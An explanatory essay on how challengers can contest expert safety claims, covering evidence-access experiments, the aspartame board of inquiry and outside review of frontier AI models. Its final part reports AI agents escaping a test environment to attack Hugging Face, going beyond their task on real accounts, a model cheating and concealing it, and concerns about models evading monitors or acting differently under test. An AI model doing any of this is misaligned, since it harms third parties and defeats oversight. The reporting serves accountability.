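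Whether 36–64 is an improvement depends on whether the original 25–75 split was accurate. If that split only reflected where the investigators happened to look first, the disadvantaged side's extra work corrected it. If it was accurate, that work made the weaker case look stronger to the judge than it was.

The experiment also paired partisans with neutral opponents. Evenly balanced evidence then reached the judge as 60–40 in the partisan's favour, and evidence that favoured the partisan by 75–25 reached the judge as 88–12. This suggests a risk in any hearing where a company's own experts face only an impartial official. However, all the students bought evidence from the same stock at the same prices, so none of them held evidence that the others could not also buy.

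Boudreau and McCubbins removed secrecy another way, by showing two experts the correct answer to a maths problem. One expert earned money if the listeners got it right and the other if they got it wrong, and the listeners didn't know which was which. The listeners still did better than people who worked alone, mainly because both experts sometimes told the truth and listeners trusted answers the experts agreed on. A threat of verification or a penalty for lying often made the experts more truthful, and small penalties could work as well as large ones. Letting the experts exchange reasons improved the listeners' answers without making the experts more honest.

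### Three failed tests

An invented example can separate what a challenger knows from how well it argues. Suppose a product has a flaw and has failed three tests that its maker does not report. A challenger can uncover each failure with probability q, independently of the others. It misses all three with probability (1 − q)³, so it uncovers at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)³.

Before the hearing, the panel gives the flaw a 30 per cent chance. A sound product has no failed tests to find, and the challenger doesn't invent any. If the challenger comes back with nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

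0.3(1 − q)³ / [0.3(1 − q)³ + 0.7].

| Chance of uncovering each failure (q) | Chance that at least one surfaces | Chance of a flaw if none surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 3% |

A challenger who finds nothing gives the panel a strong reason for confidence if they had good access, but no reason if they had no access. Their closing statement might be the same either way, so the panel can't interpret it without knowing what they were able to see.

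If the panel overestimates q, a hearing can be worse than none. Suppose the company shut the challenger out, so that q was 0, but the panel believed the challenger had good access and took q to be 0.6. The panel would conclude that the chance of a flaw was 3 per cent when it was still 30. A company could gain a lot from such a hearing, and the challenger would have helped it just by taking part.

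A challenger's speaking skill helps expose a flaw only if the challenger has found evidence of it. Let r be the probability that the panel grasps the importance of a failed test once it hears about one. The hearing then exposes the flaw with probability r[1 − (1 − q)³]. At q = 0.2, a better speaker who raises r from 0.5 to 1 doubles this probability from 24 to 49 per cent. At q = 0, it is zero however good the speaker is. A good speaker might still alarm the panel, but could do so just as easily about a sound product.

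The figures assume that the challenger finds or misses each of the three failures independently, which favours the challenger. If all three are in the same locked folder, the challenger finds all of them or none. At q = 0.2, the chance of exposure is then 20 per cent instead of 49, and finding nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 26 per cent.

### The right to ask and the price of refusing

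Courts have two ways of helping an opponent who starts out ignorant. Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to hand over evidence that the other side asks for, which raises q in the example. An adverse inference lets the people deciding count a refusal to produce evidence against the side that refuses, so they can draw a conclusion from its silence even when q stays low.

The classic example of an adverse inference comes from an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Nobody could value stones that the court hadn't seen, so the chief justice told the jury to assume the jewel was of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. This instruction meant that the goldsmith could no longer gain by hiding an ordinary stone.

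A refusal is informative only if innocent parties refuse less often than guilty ones. Suppose 80 per cent of companies with a flawed product would refuse to hand over their test records, and 10 per cent of companies with a sound product would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. If the deciders initially see a 30 per cent chance that a product is flawed, a refusal raises it to 77 per cent. If both kinds of company refused equally often, it would stay at 30 per cent. Letting companies show the records confidentially makes a refusal more informative, because protecting trade secrets is then no longer a reason to refuse.

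The rule also states an inference that participants in the experiments by Jin and colleagues and by Block and Parker often failed to draw. Telling panellists about it may not be enough, because judges' instructions had no effect in the hair-comparison experiment. A firmer version of the rule would require the organisers to treat the withheld claim as unproved, whatever the panel thought of the refusal.

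In American civil cases, Rule 26 of the federal rules of procedure requires each side to answer the other's requests for information. In *Civil Procedure*, a survey of the economics, Kobayashi and Parker (2000) explain that requests cost much less to make than to answer, so parties ask for far more than the information is worth. Since 1983 judges have been able to limit requests by weighing costs against benefits. Kobayashi and Parker add that firms expecting extensive requests have a reason not to create or keep certain records. A developer that feared disclosure might run fewer tests, or discuss worrying results only by telephone, leaving fewer records for an opponent to request.

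The federal rules can keep some records from an opponent because they limit disclosure of privileged information and of material that a party prepared for trial (Che and Severinov 2017). A company could therefore try to route sensitive testing through its lawyers. Regulators avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to file their studies before any dispute starts, as the US Food and Drug Administration did with the sweetener aspartame. An AI developer's duty to disclose would have to come from whatever law or agreement governed the hearing.

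Cross-examination is a weaker substitute for access, since it can suggest that a witness is holding something back without revealing what it is. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a party shows one piece of evidence and may be concealing a second that would settle the matter. Questioning by the other side sometimes exposes concealment and sometimes makes an honest witness look evasive. Cross-examination alone at first shifts some of the risk of error from one side to the other without changing the total. It then makes decisions worse, because parties who are less likely to win put less effort into gathering evidence.

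The results improved when the witness's own side or the court could ask further questions after cross-examination. For a given body of evidence, errors were then lower than with no cross-examination, though parties still had less reason to investigate. A citizen hearing that lets a challenger question the developer's staff should therefore let the developer's side correct a misleading answer before the panel deliberates.

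### Who pays the challenger

A right to documents is worth little to a side that can't afford to read them. If a company hands over two million pages, one person reading 500 a day would need 16 working years to finish. Language models can now do much of the first reading, but somebody still has to recognise which result matters and pay for an expert to explain it. A wealthy party can also contest each request until the other side runs out of money.

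Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure always achieved a given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. But they concluded that the inquisitorial procedure may be better because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, each side's investigation depends mainly on its wealth, which can lead to large inequalities.

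Equal budgets may not be necessary. In the three-test example, raising q from 0 to 0.2 adds 49 percentage points to the chance of exposing the flaw, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 adds 45. If the cost of access rises in proportion to q, a modest grant could therefore provide just over half of the total gain, but it won't help if the company can keep q at zero.

Canada tried public funding and compulsory disclosure together in an inquiry into plans for a gas pipeline from the Arctic through the Mackenzie Valley. The federal government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge, to lead it in 1974. The pipeline companies had already spent years on engineering and environmental studies. Berger required participants to list the relevant studies they held, so that others could ask for them, and persuaded the government to pay for groups that could not otherwise have taken part.

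Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern municipalities and local businesses shared about 1.8 million Canadian dollars in grants. To qualify, a group had to show that it represented an interest the inquiry ought to hear, had an established record of concern for that interest and lacked the money to take part. It also had to explain how it would spend its grant and account for the money afterwards. The groups hired lawyers and experts, presented their own evidence and cross-examined the companies' witnesses at formal hearings in Yellowknife.

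In 1977 Berger recommended that no pipeline ever cross the northern Yukon and that any pipeline in the Mackenzie Valley wait ten years, so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first. The funded experts were only part of the reason. Berger also travelled to 35 communities, where nearly a thousand people spoke, and much of what they told him about hunting, land and earlier broken promises wasn't in anyone's files.

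## The aspartame inquiry: a hearing on a company's own safety studies

In January 1980 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a hearing on a narrower question than Berger's, whether the artificial sweetener aspartame was safe. The argument was largely about animal studies that the manufacturer had carried out or paid for, whereas the pipeline companies' studies were only part of the evidence Berger heard. Three scientists heard the manufacturer, an opposing expert and the FDA's food specialists, and ruled that aspartame should stay off the market until it had been tested further. Nine months later the head of the FDA overruled them.

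### A petition with 168 studies

G.D. Searle, a drug company near Chicago, began developing aspartame in 1965. Under American law, a company that wants to sell a food additive has the burden of proving to a "reasonable certainty" that the additive is harmless.

Searle eventually submitted 168 studies or analyses, 119 of them before the first approval, according to *Food Additive Approval Process Followed for Aspartame* (1987), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress. The FDA considered seven of them crucial to approving aspartame in dry foods. Two of those seven only re-examined brains from animals in the others.

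In July 1974 the FDA approved aspartame for products such as breakfast cereal, chewing gum and powdered drinks. Objections came from John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis who studied how certain amino acids damage the brain, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer. They gave up their right to a formal hearing before an administrative law judge in return for a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of independent scientists, which the FDA had never tried before. Searle, aspartame's manufacturer, agreed to wait for the result.

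### The audit of Searle's studies

Before the board could meet, FDA investigators found problems in Searle's research on two drugs already on sale. In July 1975 the FDA's Commissioner appointed a task force, which examined 25 animal studies of seven Searle products, including 11 studies of aspartame. The task force found that technicians had not kept accurate records of the animals' condition and that researchers had departed from their written plans. *NutraSweet* (1987), an investigation by the news agency UPI, quotes the task force's conclusion that the FDA had "no basis" for relying on the integrity of Searle's data. The FDA suspended its approval of aspartame in December 1975.

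The FDA also asked federal prosecutors to investigate. A grand jury indicted nobody, but UPI reports that the jury never explored the allegations about aspartame. The time limit for prosecuting those allegations ran out in October 1977.

The FDA then chose 15 aspartame studies for a closer check. Nine were crucial, including two that mattered for a later application to use aspartame in soft drinks. The objectors had suggested another three, and the FDA picked the last three at random. The FDA's own team checked three of the 15, and pathologists from a consortium of universities checked the other 12. Searle paid the pathologists under a contract that gave neither Searle nor the FDA control over their work.

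The pathologists examined 39,000 tissue sections from 4,900 animals without knowing which animals had eaten aspartame, then compared their diagnoses with the original ones. They found many small discrepancies but few, if any, that would change a final figure by more than 5 per cent.

The FDA team found more problems. One of the three studies it reviewed tested DKP, a chemical that forms when aspartame breaks down. The researchers might have mixed the feed so badly that the rats could eat around the DKP. FDA officials could not rule this out, but they noted that some effects, such as lower cholesterol, were stronger at higher doses, which would be odd if the rats were avoiding the chemical. They decided that none of the problems would significantly alter the studies' conclusions.

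This check, which the FDA called authentication, was meant to establish whether Searle's reports matched its records. It did not cover whether the experiments were well designed or whether aspartame was safe. The pathologists delivered their report in December 1978, and in March 1979 the FDA decided that the board could go ahead.

### How the board worked

Searle, the objectors and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated candidates for the board, and the acting Commissioner chose one from each list. The chairman, the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, came from the Bureau's list, the pathologist Peter Lampert from the objectors' and the nutritional biochemist Vernon Young from Searle's. Searle and the Bureau had both supported approval, but all three members voted against it.

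The FDA issued rules for such boards in April 1979 and has amended them since. *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979), in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), requires each participant to hand over the factual documents in its main files on the disputed issues, including unfavourable ones. Internal deliberations and material prepared for the hearing are exempt. A party that does not comply in good faith loses its right to a hearing. That penalty would have little effect on a company that already had approval and wanted no hearing, but Searle could not sell aspartame until the dispute was over.

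The rules describe a scientific inquiry, not a trial. Nobody may interrupt a speaker. The board members ask the questions. Other participants may comment briefly and suggest more questions, but they may ask questions directly only if the chairman thinks it will help.

At the aspartame hearing, one direct question showed how little evidence an expert had for a suspicion, and a listener with no training in pathology could have followed the exchange. A consultant to Olney said he suspected that some of the rats in a control group, which should have eaten no aspartame, had eaten it. A consultant to Searle asked whether he had any evidence. He admitted that he had none, apart from an earlier Commissioner's criticism of Searle's laboratory.

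The board had to answer three questions:

1. Could aspartame, alone or with the related amino acid glutamate, contribute to brain damage or disturb the hormonal system?
2. Could it cause brain tumours in rats?
3. Given the answers, should the FDA allow it in food and, if so, with what labels?

Olney prompted the second question. While preparing for the hearing in 1978, he searched the FDA's files and found a study that reported brain tumours in 12 of 320 rats fed aspartame and in none of the 120 controls. The Bureau had asked about tumours in this study in 1973 and had been satisfied by a second study. The Bureau disagreed with Olney, but the Commissioner at the time added the question anyway. Olney could find the study because Searle had been required to file its studies with the FDA, which gave him far more to work from than a company's summary.

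The third question took the board further than Kantrowitz's science court, whose judges would have made no policy recommendations. The law had already set the standard for how much risk the public should accept, but the board still had to judge how much doubt was compatible with "reasonable certainty".

### Brain damage and the margin of safety

The hearing lasted three days. Both sides accepted that aspartame's two main components, phenylalanine and aspartic acid, could damage the brain in large amounts, but they disagreed about whether anybody would consume enough.

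FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), the Commissioner's final decision, reports that the board used an intake of 34 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, which only 1 per cent of consumers would exceed. When adults took about that much in one sitting, the phenylalanine in their blood rose from 6 to 11 micromoles per decilitre, which is within the normal range after a meal. The danger level was 100 for most people and 50 for pregnant women. A 60-kilogram adult would have to swallow about 600 sweetener tablets at once to reach 50.

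The board found that aspartame would not increase the risk of brain damage. The label needed a warning for people with phenylketonuria, an inherited condition that stops them from processing phenylalanine normally. Olney still wanted a study of children who consumed aspartame and glutamate together, but the safety margin was so wide that a modest error in any one estimate would not have changed the board's finding.

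### Which control rate to use

There was no such margin on tumours. The argument was about two studies of the same strain of rat. In the two-year study, rats began eating aspartame after weaning. In the lifetime study, exposure began in the womb. The pathologists later found one tumour among the controls in the two-year study, and the final counts were:

| Study | Controls with brain tumours | Aspartame-fed rats with brain tumours |
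|---|---|---|
| Two-year study | 1 of 119 (0.8%) | 12 of 320 (3.8%) |
| Lifetime study | 4 of 115 (3.5%) | 5 of 155 (3.2%) |

Rats sometimes develop brain tumours for no known reason, so interpreting these figures requires an estimate of how many tumours to expect without aspartame. The board relied mainly on published studies of the same general strain and settled on a rate of about 0.7 per cent. The aspartame-fed rats in the two-year study had five times as many tumours as that rate predicted. So did the controls in the lifetime study, a result the board called "bizarre". It therefore disregarded the lifetime study, which could then offer no reassurance about the two-year result.

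The Bureau and Searle argued that the published rates were too low. Searle's pathologists had examined seven or eight sections of each brain under a microscope, and people who look harder find more tumours. The researchers who had reported the lowest rate, 0.09 per cent, had later said that the true figure was probably nearer 1 per cent. The National Cancer Institute had found tumours in 8 of 368 untreated rats, or 2.2 per cent. Those rats came from the same supplier as Searle's, and at least some of them had lived at a laboratory that Searle had used. Across Searle's three rat studies, 7 of 356 controls had tumours, which was almost the same rate.

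On this view, nothing was wrong with the lifetime study, and its treated rats should have been compared with the controls in the same experiment. By that comparison, the study showed no effect.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice mattered for the two-year study. If the natural rate is 0.7 per cent, 320 rats should have about two tumours, and 12 or more would turn up by chance less than once in 100,000 such experiments. At 2.2 per cent, the expected number is seven, and 12 or more would turn up about once in 20. Comparing the treated rats with the study's own controls gives a similar result. If aspartame had no effect and the 13 tumours fell at random among all 439 rats, the controls would get one or none about 9 per cent of the time. (These sums ignore differences in sex and survival, which the Bureau's own tests took into account.)

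The higher rate therefore makes an alarming result ambiguous, but it does not prove safety. Tumour counts in small control groups also vary by chance. Data that Searle submitted after the hearing included four groups of 100 untreated rats, kept at the same time, with four, three, one and no tumours. Such variation could explain the high count in the lifetime study's controls or, equally, the low count in the two-year study's controls.

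### Two dead rats and one unusual tumour

The board had other reasons for concern about the two-year study, but most were weak. For example, it mistakenly thought that two rats with tumours had died at 8 and 16 weeks old, which would have suggested that aspartame made tumours appear early. They had died at about 69 and 76 weeks, as the Bureau and Searle pointed out in their written objections to the decision.

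The board also saw signs that more aspartame caused more tumours. It had combined the two lower-dose groups, which had five tumours in total, and the two higher-dose groups, which had seven. Taken separately, the four treated groups had four, one, five and two tumours in order of increasing dose, so the number did not rise steadily.

One tumour was harder to dismiss. A female rat on the highest dose died at 12 weeks of a medulloblastoma, which usually arises in embryonic tissue. When the statisticians counted this tumour, their tests for a trend among females gave probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Without it, the probabilities were 0.15 and 0.13. The Bureau argued that the tumour had probably started before birth, whereas the rat first ate aspartame at four weeks. That is biologically sensible, and no such tumour appeared in the lifetime study, where exposure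 began before birth. But excluding an inconvenient case after seeing the results is also a well-known way to bias an analysis.

On 1 October 1980 the board concluded that Searle's studies had not ruled out aspartame as a cause of brain tumours, and it revoked the 1974 approval pending further animal tests.

### The Commissioner's reversal

The ruling would stand unless the Commissioner overturned it. To prepare for the Commissioner's decision, the FDA set up a panel of scientists from other parts of the agency, led by a government lawyer. FDA rules barred the panel and the Commissioner from discussing the case privately with the Bureau or anyone who had taken part in the hearing.

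Three of the five panel members who reviewed the tumour question did not think the studies had shown aspartame to be safe. The board had already complained that the lifetime study used too few rats, and the panel's statisticians estimated that studies this small had only a 28 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 5 percentage points in the tumour rate. A 90 per cent chance would have required 320 rats of each sex in every dose group, instead of 40. Other members replied that the groups were only slightly smaller than the FDA's usual standard, and that the high doses, up to 400 times the permitted human intake, compensated for the small groups. High doses make an effect easier to detect only if the effect grows with the dose.

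Arthur Hull Hayes, a pharmacologist who had been Commissioner for less than three months, approved aspartame for dry foods on 18 July 1981. He accepted the board's finding on brain damage but rejected its finding on tumours. He reasoned that the board's estimate of the natural tumour rate was too low, that both studies were negative when compared with their own controls, that the medulloblastoma was probably unrelated to aspartame, and that the board had got the two rats' ages wrong.

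Hayes also cited a new Japanese study of 860 rats of another strain, which found one brain tumour among the controls and five across the four treated groups. Searle had submitted it after the board's ruling, so neither the board nor Olney could question it at the hearing. Hayes wrote that he would have reached the same conclusion without it. If so, he could have left out a study that nobody on the other side had challenged.

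Some critics suspected political or commercial influence. UPI found that more than ten federal officials involved in the review, including Hayes, later took jobs linked to the industry. On the day of the board's ruling, Searle had also sued to stop the Commissioner from delaying. The panel members said they felt pressed to hurry but denied any pressure to reach a particular answer, and the GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured Hayes. Later jobs may be a good reason for stricter employment rules, but they don't show why an official made an earlier decision.

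### What the board declined to examine

Olney and Turner had asked the board to consider how well Searle had carried out its experiments, and they produced a photograph of feed from the DKP study that showed lumps of the chemical. The board refused, saying that it could not make "a retrospective quality inspection" of all the studies and that it believed the earlier audit had already made one.

It was right that three people sitting for three days could not have repeated an audit that took more than a year and covered thousands of animals. But the refusal left a gap, which Hayes recognised in his decision. An experiment can be genuine and its results correctly reported, yet be so badly run that the results mean nothing. The FDA's chief lawyer had told Turner in 1977 that he could raise such questions at the hearing.

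Hayes nevertheless denied Turner a new hearing. He wrote that the auditors had examined how the studies were run as well as the records, and that Turner had not used their 1,062-page report to identify any serious fault. He also wrote that the lumpy feed in the photograph came from a batch made to test the mixture's stability, not one the rats had eaten. These are good answers to the specific complaints, but they would have been more convincing if the auditors had given them in public, in reply to questions from Olney.

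A citizen panel on frontier AI would have the same limitation as the board, to a greater degree. It could hear arguments about what a developer's test results mean, but someone else would first have to check the logs to confirm that the tests were run as described.

### A finding that the Commissioner had to answer

In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) treats the aspartame inquiry as evidence against court-like hearings. She argues that the board was fairly good at bringing out where the scientists disagreed but gave the FDA little help in deciding what to do. She contrasts the inquiry with the FDA's review of sulphites, preservatives that had caused severe reactions in some people with asthma. In that review, an expert panel published a draft, heard from consumers and industry at a public meeting, and changed its advice from warning labels to a ban on some uses.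 The FDA followed the revised advice without serious opposition.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differed in more than procedure. Doctors had already reported deaths from sulphites, whereas the aspartame board had to interpret a few rat tumours with one company's main new product at stake. A friendlier meeting might not have produced agreement about the control rate.

Jasanoff also describes the board's findings as merely advisory, which understates their effect. If the Commissioner had done nothing, aspartame would have stayed off the market. To reverse the board, he had to publish detailed reasons, which anyone can now check against the tumour counts. An advisory panel whose objections lapse when an official ignores them has much less influence, even if it hears the same evidence.

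Giving the final decision to an official also had a drawback. Hayes was not an outsider, because he ran the agency whose Bureau of Foods had argued for approval at the hearing. The ban on private discussions only kept the Bureau's staff away from him while he decided.

### Later assessments of aspartame

The FDA allowed aspartame in soft drinks in 1983 and raised the acceptable daily intake from 20 to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. When the GAO interviewed two of the board's members in 1986, neither wanted the approval withdrawn.

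Nauta still defended the original ruling. He told the investigators that he did not believe aspartame caused cancer and accepted that the board had made a mistake about the two rats, but he would have liked firmer proof before aspartame went on sale. The other member they interviewed thought Searle had adequately answered the board's questions.

The European Food Safety Authority reviewed the evidence again in 2013 and concluded that aspartame was safe at the levels people were consuming. In July 2023 two expert groups linked to the World Health Organization released their findings together. One, the International Agency for Research on Cancer, classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", citing limited evidence, mainly about liver cancer. This classification concerns whether a substance could cause cancer at all, not how likely it is to do so at ordinary doses. The other, a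 joint committee on food additives, did consider doses. It found no convincing evidence of harm and kept its daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. To exceed that limit, a 70-kilogram adult would have to drink more than about nine to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day. The FDA disagreed that the studies justified the cancer agency's classification and still permits aspartame, with the warning for people with phenylketonuria.

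## What an opposing expert can find out about a frontier AI model

John Olney found the rat tumours by searching files that Searle had to send to the FDA. An expert who opposed an AI company in late 2026 would have no such files to search. They could use the released model, read what the company had published about it, and read reviews by the few outside organisations that the company had given access. That may be enough to build a case on some claims, but it usually isn't enough for the most serious ones.

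### Who runs the tests

Outsiders test a frontier model before its release at the developer's invitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Some groups run their own tests, others review the company's methods, and individual specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Before GPT-5's release, for example, outside groups tested whether the model could deceive its overseers and whether it could plan laboratory work.

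A review of methods gives outsiders the least control over the evidence. OpenAI chose this arrangement for gpt-oss, a model that anybody can download and alter. The company trained the model to be dangerous in order to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Outside reviewers read the results and recommended changes but did not repeat the experiment, because few organisations other than the large developers have the equipment. Such reviewers may notice a badly designed test, but they can't find out whether a second run would have given a different result. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, which gives an opposing expert a list of questions to ask.

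Government institutes provide some evidence that depends less on the company. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported five of its own evaluations of hacking ability, alongside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The institute has also published findings that a developer would not have welcomed. In a letter to OpenAI, Representative Casar's office (2026) noted that the institute had revealed two unsanctioned actions by agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) running on GPT-5.6 Sol. During the institute's security tests, the agents had engaged with real accounts and services outside the test, though the task did not require it.

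That disclosure is evidence against the suspicion that outside testers always protect the companies that give them access. But a government institute risks less by annoying a developer than a small evaluation firm does.

### What the company reports

An expert who has only the published documents can still compare them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. A comparison can show that a company has stopped reporting a test, but not what the result was.

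Companies also remove passages on purpose. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report marks an entire appendix as redacted. Anthropic says it redacted parts of its report on Claude Opus 4.6 because some would help people misuse a model and others would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. Both reasons can be legitimate, but a reader who can't see a redacted passage can't tell whether either reason applies to it.

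A company that redacts a report can let an outside reviewer read the full text. METR read the unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. A citizen panel could rely on a check like this without learning any secrets. The panel would have to trust the reviewer only on whether the company had a good reason to withhold the passage.

OpenAI's contracts with outside testers restrict more than the disclosure of trade secrets. The excerpts OpenAI has published require testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They also make confidential the output of any model version the public can't use, along with the testers' own findings from it. This second restriction ends once OpenAI releases the version. But experts on biological weapons often need to test a version that answers every request, however harmful, and OpenAI doesn't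 intend to release that version. Their findings could therefore stay confidential indefinitely.

OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and points to published reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. These reports show that the company lets evaluators publish, but not whether it has ever stopped one from doing so. One of the excerpts also makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester might not be free to explain why it hasn't published.

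Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such admission in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

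An opposing expert who tested the public product during those eleven months would have found the filters working. The company's logs would not have helped much either, because the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of suspicious exchanges. Anyone looking for misuse would have had to search the raw transcripts.

### How outside access changed one account

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Early accounts suggested that one or two agents had attacked the site. METR, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, found that roughly 700 had attacked it over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

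OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed everything. US Representative Greg Casar had asked for the logs on 10 August. After OpenAI replied, Casar's office (2026) called the response insufficient because the company had "failed to release the logs". A week later Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed those incidents.

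METR learned much more than either politician because OpenAI gave it access. The politicians could only ask, since individual members of Congress can't compel a company to answer a letter. A citizen panel with no legal powers would be in the same position.

According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have deeper access in future investigations, so that they can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It would also help to retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. An opposing expert could usefully request most of this, but retraining a frontier model is so expensive that only the developer is likely to do it.

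### What METR saw and where it disagreed

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could question the finished model and a "railfree" version, whose name suggests it lacked the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software, answered a questionnaire about risk, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR's list of what it received doesn't include OpenAI's internal logs, so METR depended on OpenAI to pick out the relevant incidents.

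Anthropic gave METR a different mix of information for two reviews of Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. One review covered the risk of sabotage, meaning harm from a model that deliberately acts against the people it works for, and the other covered the automation of research. METR received internal documents, including a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But it saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with five employees about their answers to an Anthropic survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it could not check.

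METR substantially disagreed with both of Anthropic's arguments. On research, Anthropic had reasoned that the danger from automation was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of Anthropic's researchers. METR replied that AI might still progress dangerously fast if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. A model might become dangerous in biology first, a possibility METR lacked the expertise to judge.

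On sabotage, METR (2026) doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. It thought the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they had probably missed more. METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

METR's agreement on sabotage, like its agreement on research, relied partly on evidence from after the release. It wrote that it would have been less confident if people had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A citizen panel that met before the release would have had to decide without that evidence.

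The research review came too late to help such a panel. METR began in early March, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March and published in May, when the model had been on sale for months. METR wrote two versions of its review, one of Anthropic's original report and one of the report with Anthropic's planned corrections. In the second, METR found no problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence. METR recommended that readers use the first, and a panel should do the same, because a developer's original report shows what it would have published if nobody had checked.

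### Two readings of the same misbehaviour

The hardest part of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to explain to a lay panel is why METR found the model's bad behaviour reassuring in one respect. The model sometimes cheated and concealed what it had done. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring could catch such open misconduct, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as seeking power. METR said it might worry more if a later model looked much better behaved, because that model might have learned to hide its bad behaviour.

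The reasoning is sound but limited, since it allows either a bad record or a clean one to be read as worrying or reassuring. The right reading depends on how much of the misbehaviour the company's monitoring catches. Ten reported incidents could mean that about one more went unnoticed, if the monitoring catches nine in ten, or about 90 more, if it catches one in ten.

An opposing expert could ask how the company measured its detection rate. The company might, for instance, have planted known examples of misconduct and counted how many the monitors flagged. A panel could understand the answer without knowing how models work.

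The Hugging Face attack made this question more urgent. In June, METR had praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal deployments. The intrusion came a few weeks later, and Representative Casar's office inferred from the two companies' disclosures that it went on for several days before OpenAI knew about it. The agents had escaped from a test environment, so METR's praise may not have covered the systems that failed. But a panel that heard only the praise might reasonably have assumed that it did.

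### What it takes to contest a claim

Safety claims differ in how hard they are for an outsider to contest. Four claims about Anthropic's models, all from its 2026 system cards and risk reports, need four different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | What a challenger needs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 clearly improves on Sonnet 4.6 at tasks such as coding (Anthropic) | The public model |
| Claude Mythos 5 falls short of the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic) | The model without its safeguards, before release |
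| Claude Fable 5.1 speeds up Anthropic's own AI research no more than current trends would predict (Anthropic) | Internal records |
| The risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 would substantially enable a catastrophe is very low | Tests that nobody has yet designed |

Where the comparison between the two Sonnet models rests on published benchmarks, any challenger with enough money can check it by running the same questions on both. But on a benchmark of 500 tasks, two equally good models that each succeed about half the time will typically differ by around three percentage points by chance. The challenger also needs to know which tools and settings the company used, and can't repeat the company's internal benchmarks.

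Some claims about safeguards belong in the same category. If a company says that its model will not explain how to make a certain poison, getting the recipe from the model once refutes the claim, but many failed attempts don't prove it, because someone more inventive may still succeed.

The claim about weapons is harder to check from outside. If the public version of a model refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks useful information or a filter blocked the answer. Only someone with an unfiltered version can tell which. This access would be valuable because Anthropic said its judgement about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

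Anthropic would have good reasons to restrict access to that version. It could let a vetted biologist use it in a secure room, and the biologist could then tell a panel, without repeating the dangerous parts, whether the model's help went beyond what a textbook offers. The panel would then depend on both the biologist and Anthropic.

To work out how much Fable 5.1 speeds up research inside Anthropic, an opposing expert would need to know how fast projects moved before and after staff had the model, how much of its work they threw away and what else changed at the time. No amount of testing would settle the question. METR's outside tests measured what the model could do on METR's tasks, which is only indirect evidence of what it did for Anthropic's staff.

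Internal records also help to reveal rare events. Suppose an agent tries to evade its monitors once in every 10,000 tasks. An outside tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no attempts. A company whose staff have given the agent a million tasks could expect to find about 100, if it kept the transcripts and knew what to look for. An opposing expert with the right to search those transcripts could learn more in an afternoon than in weeks of separate testing.

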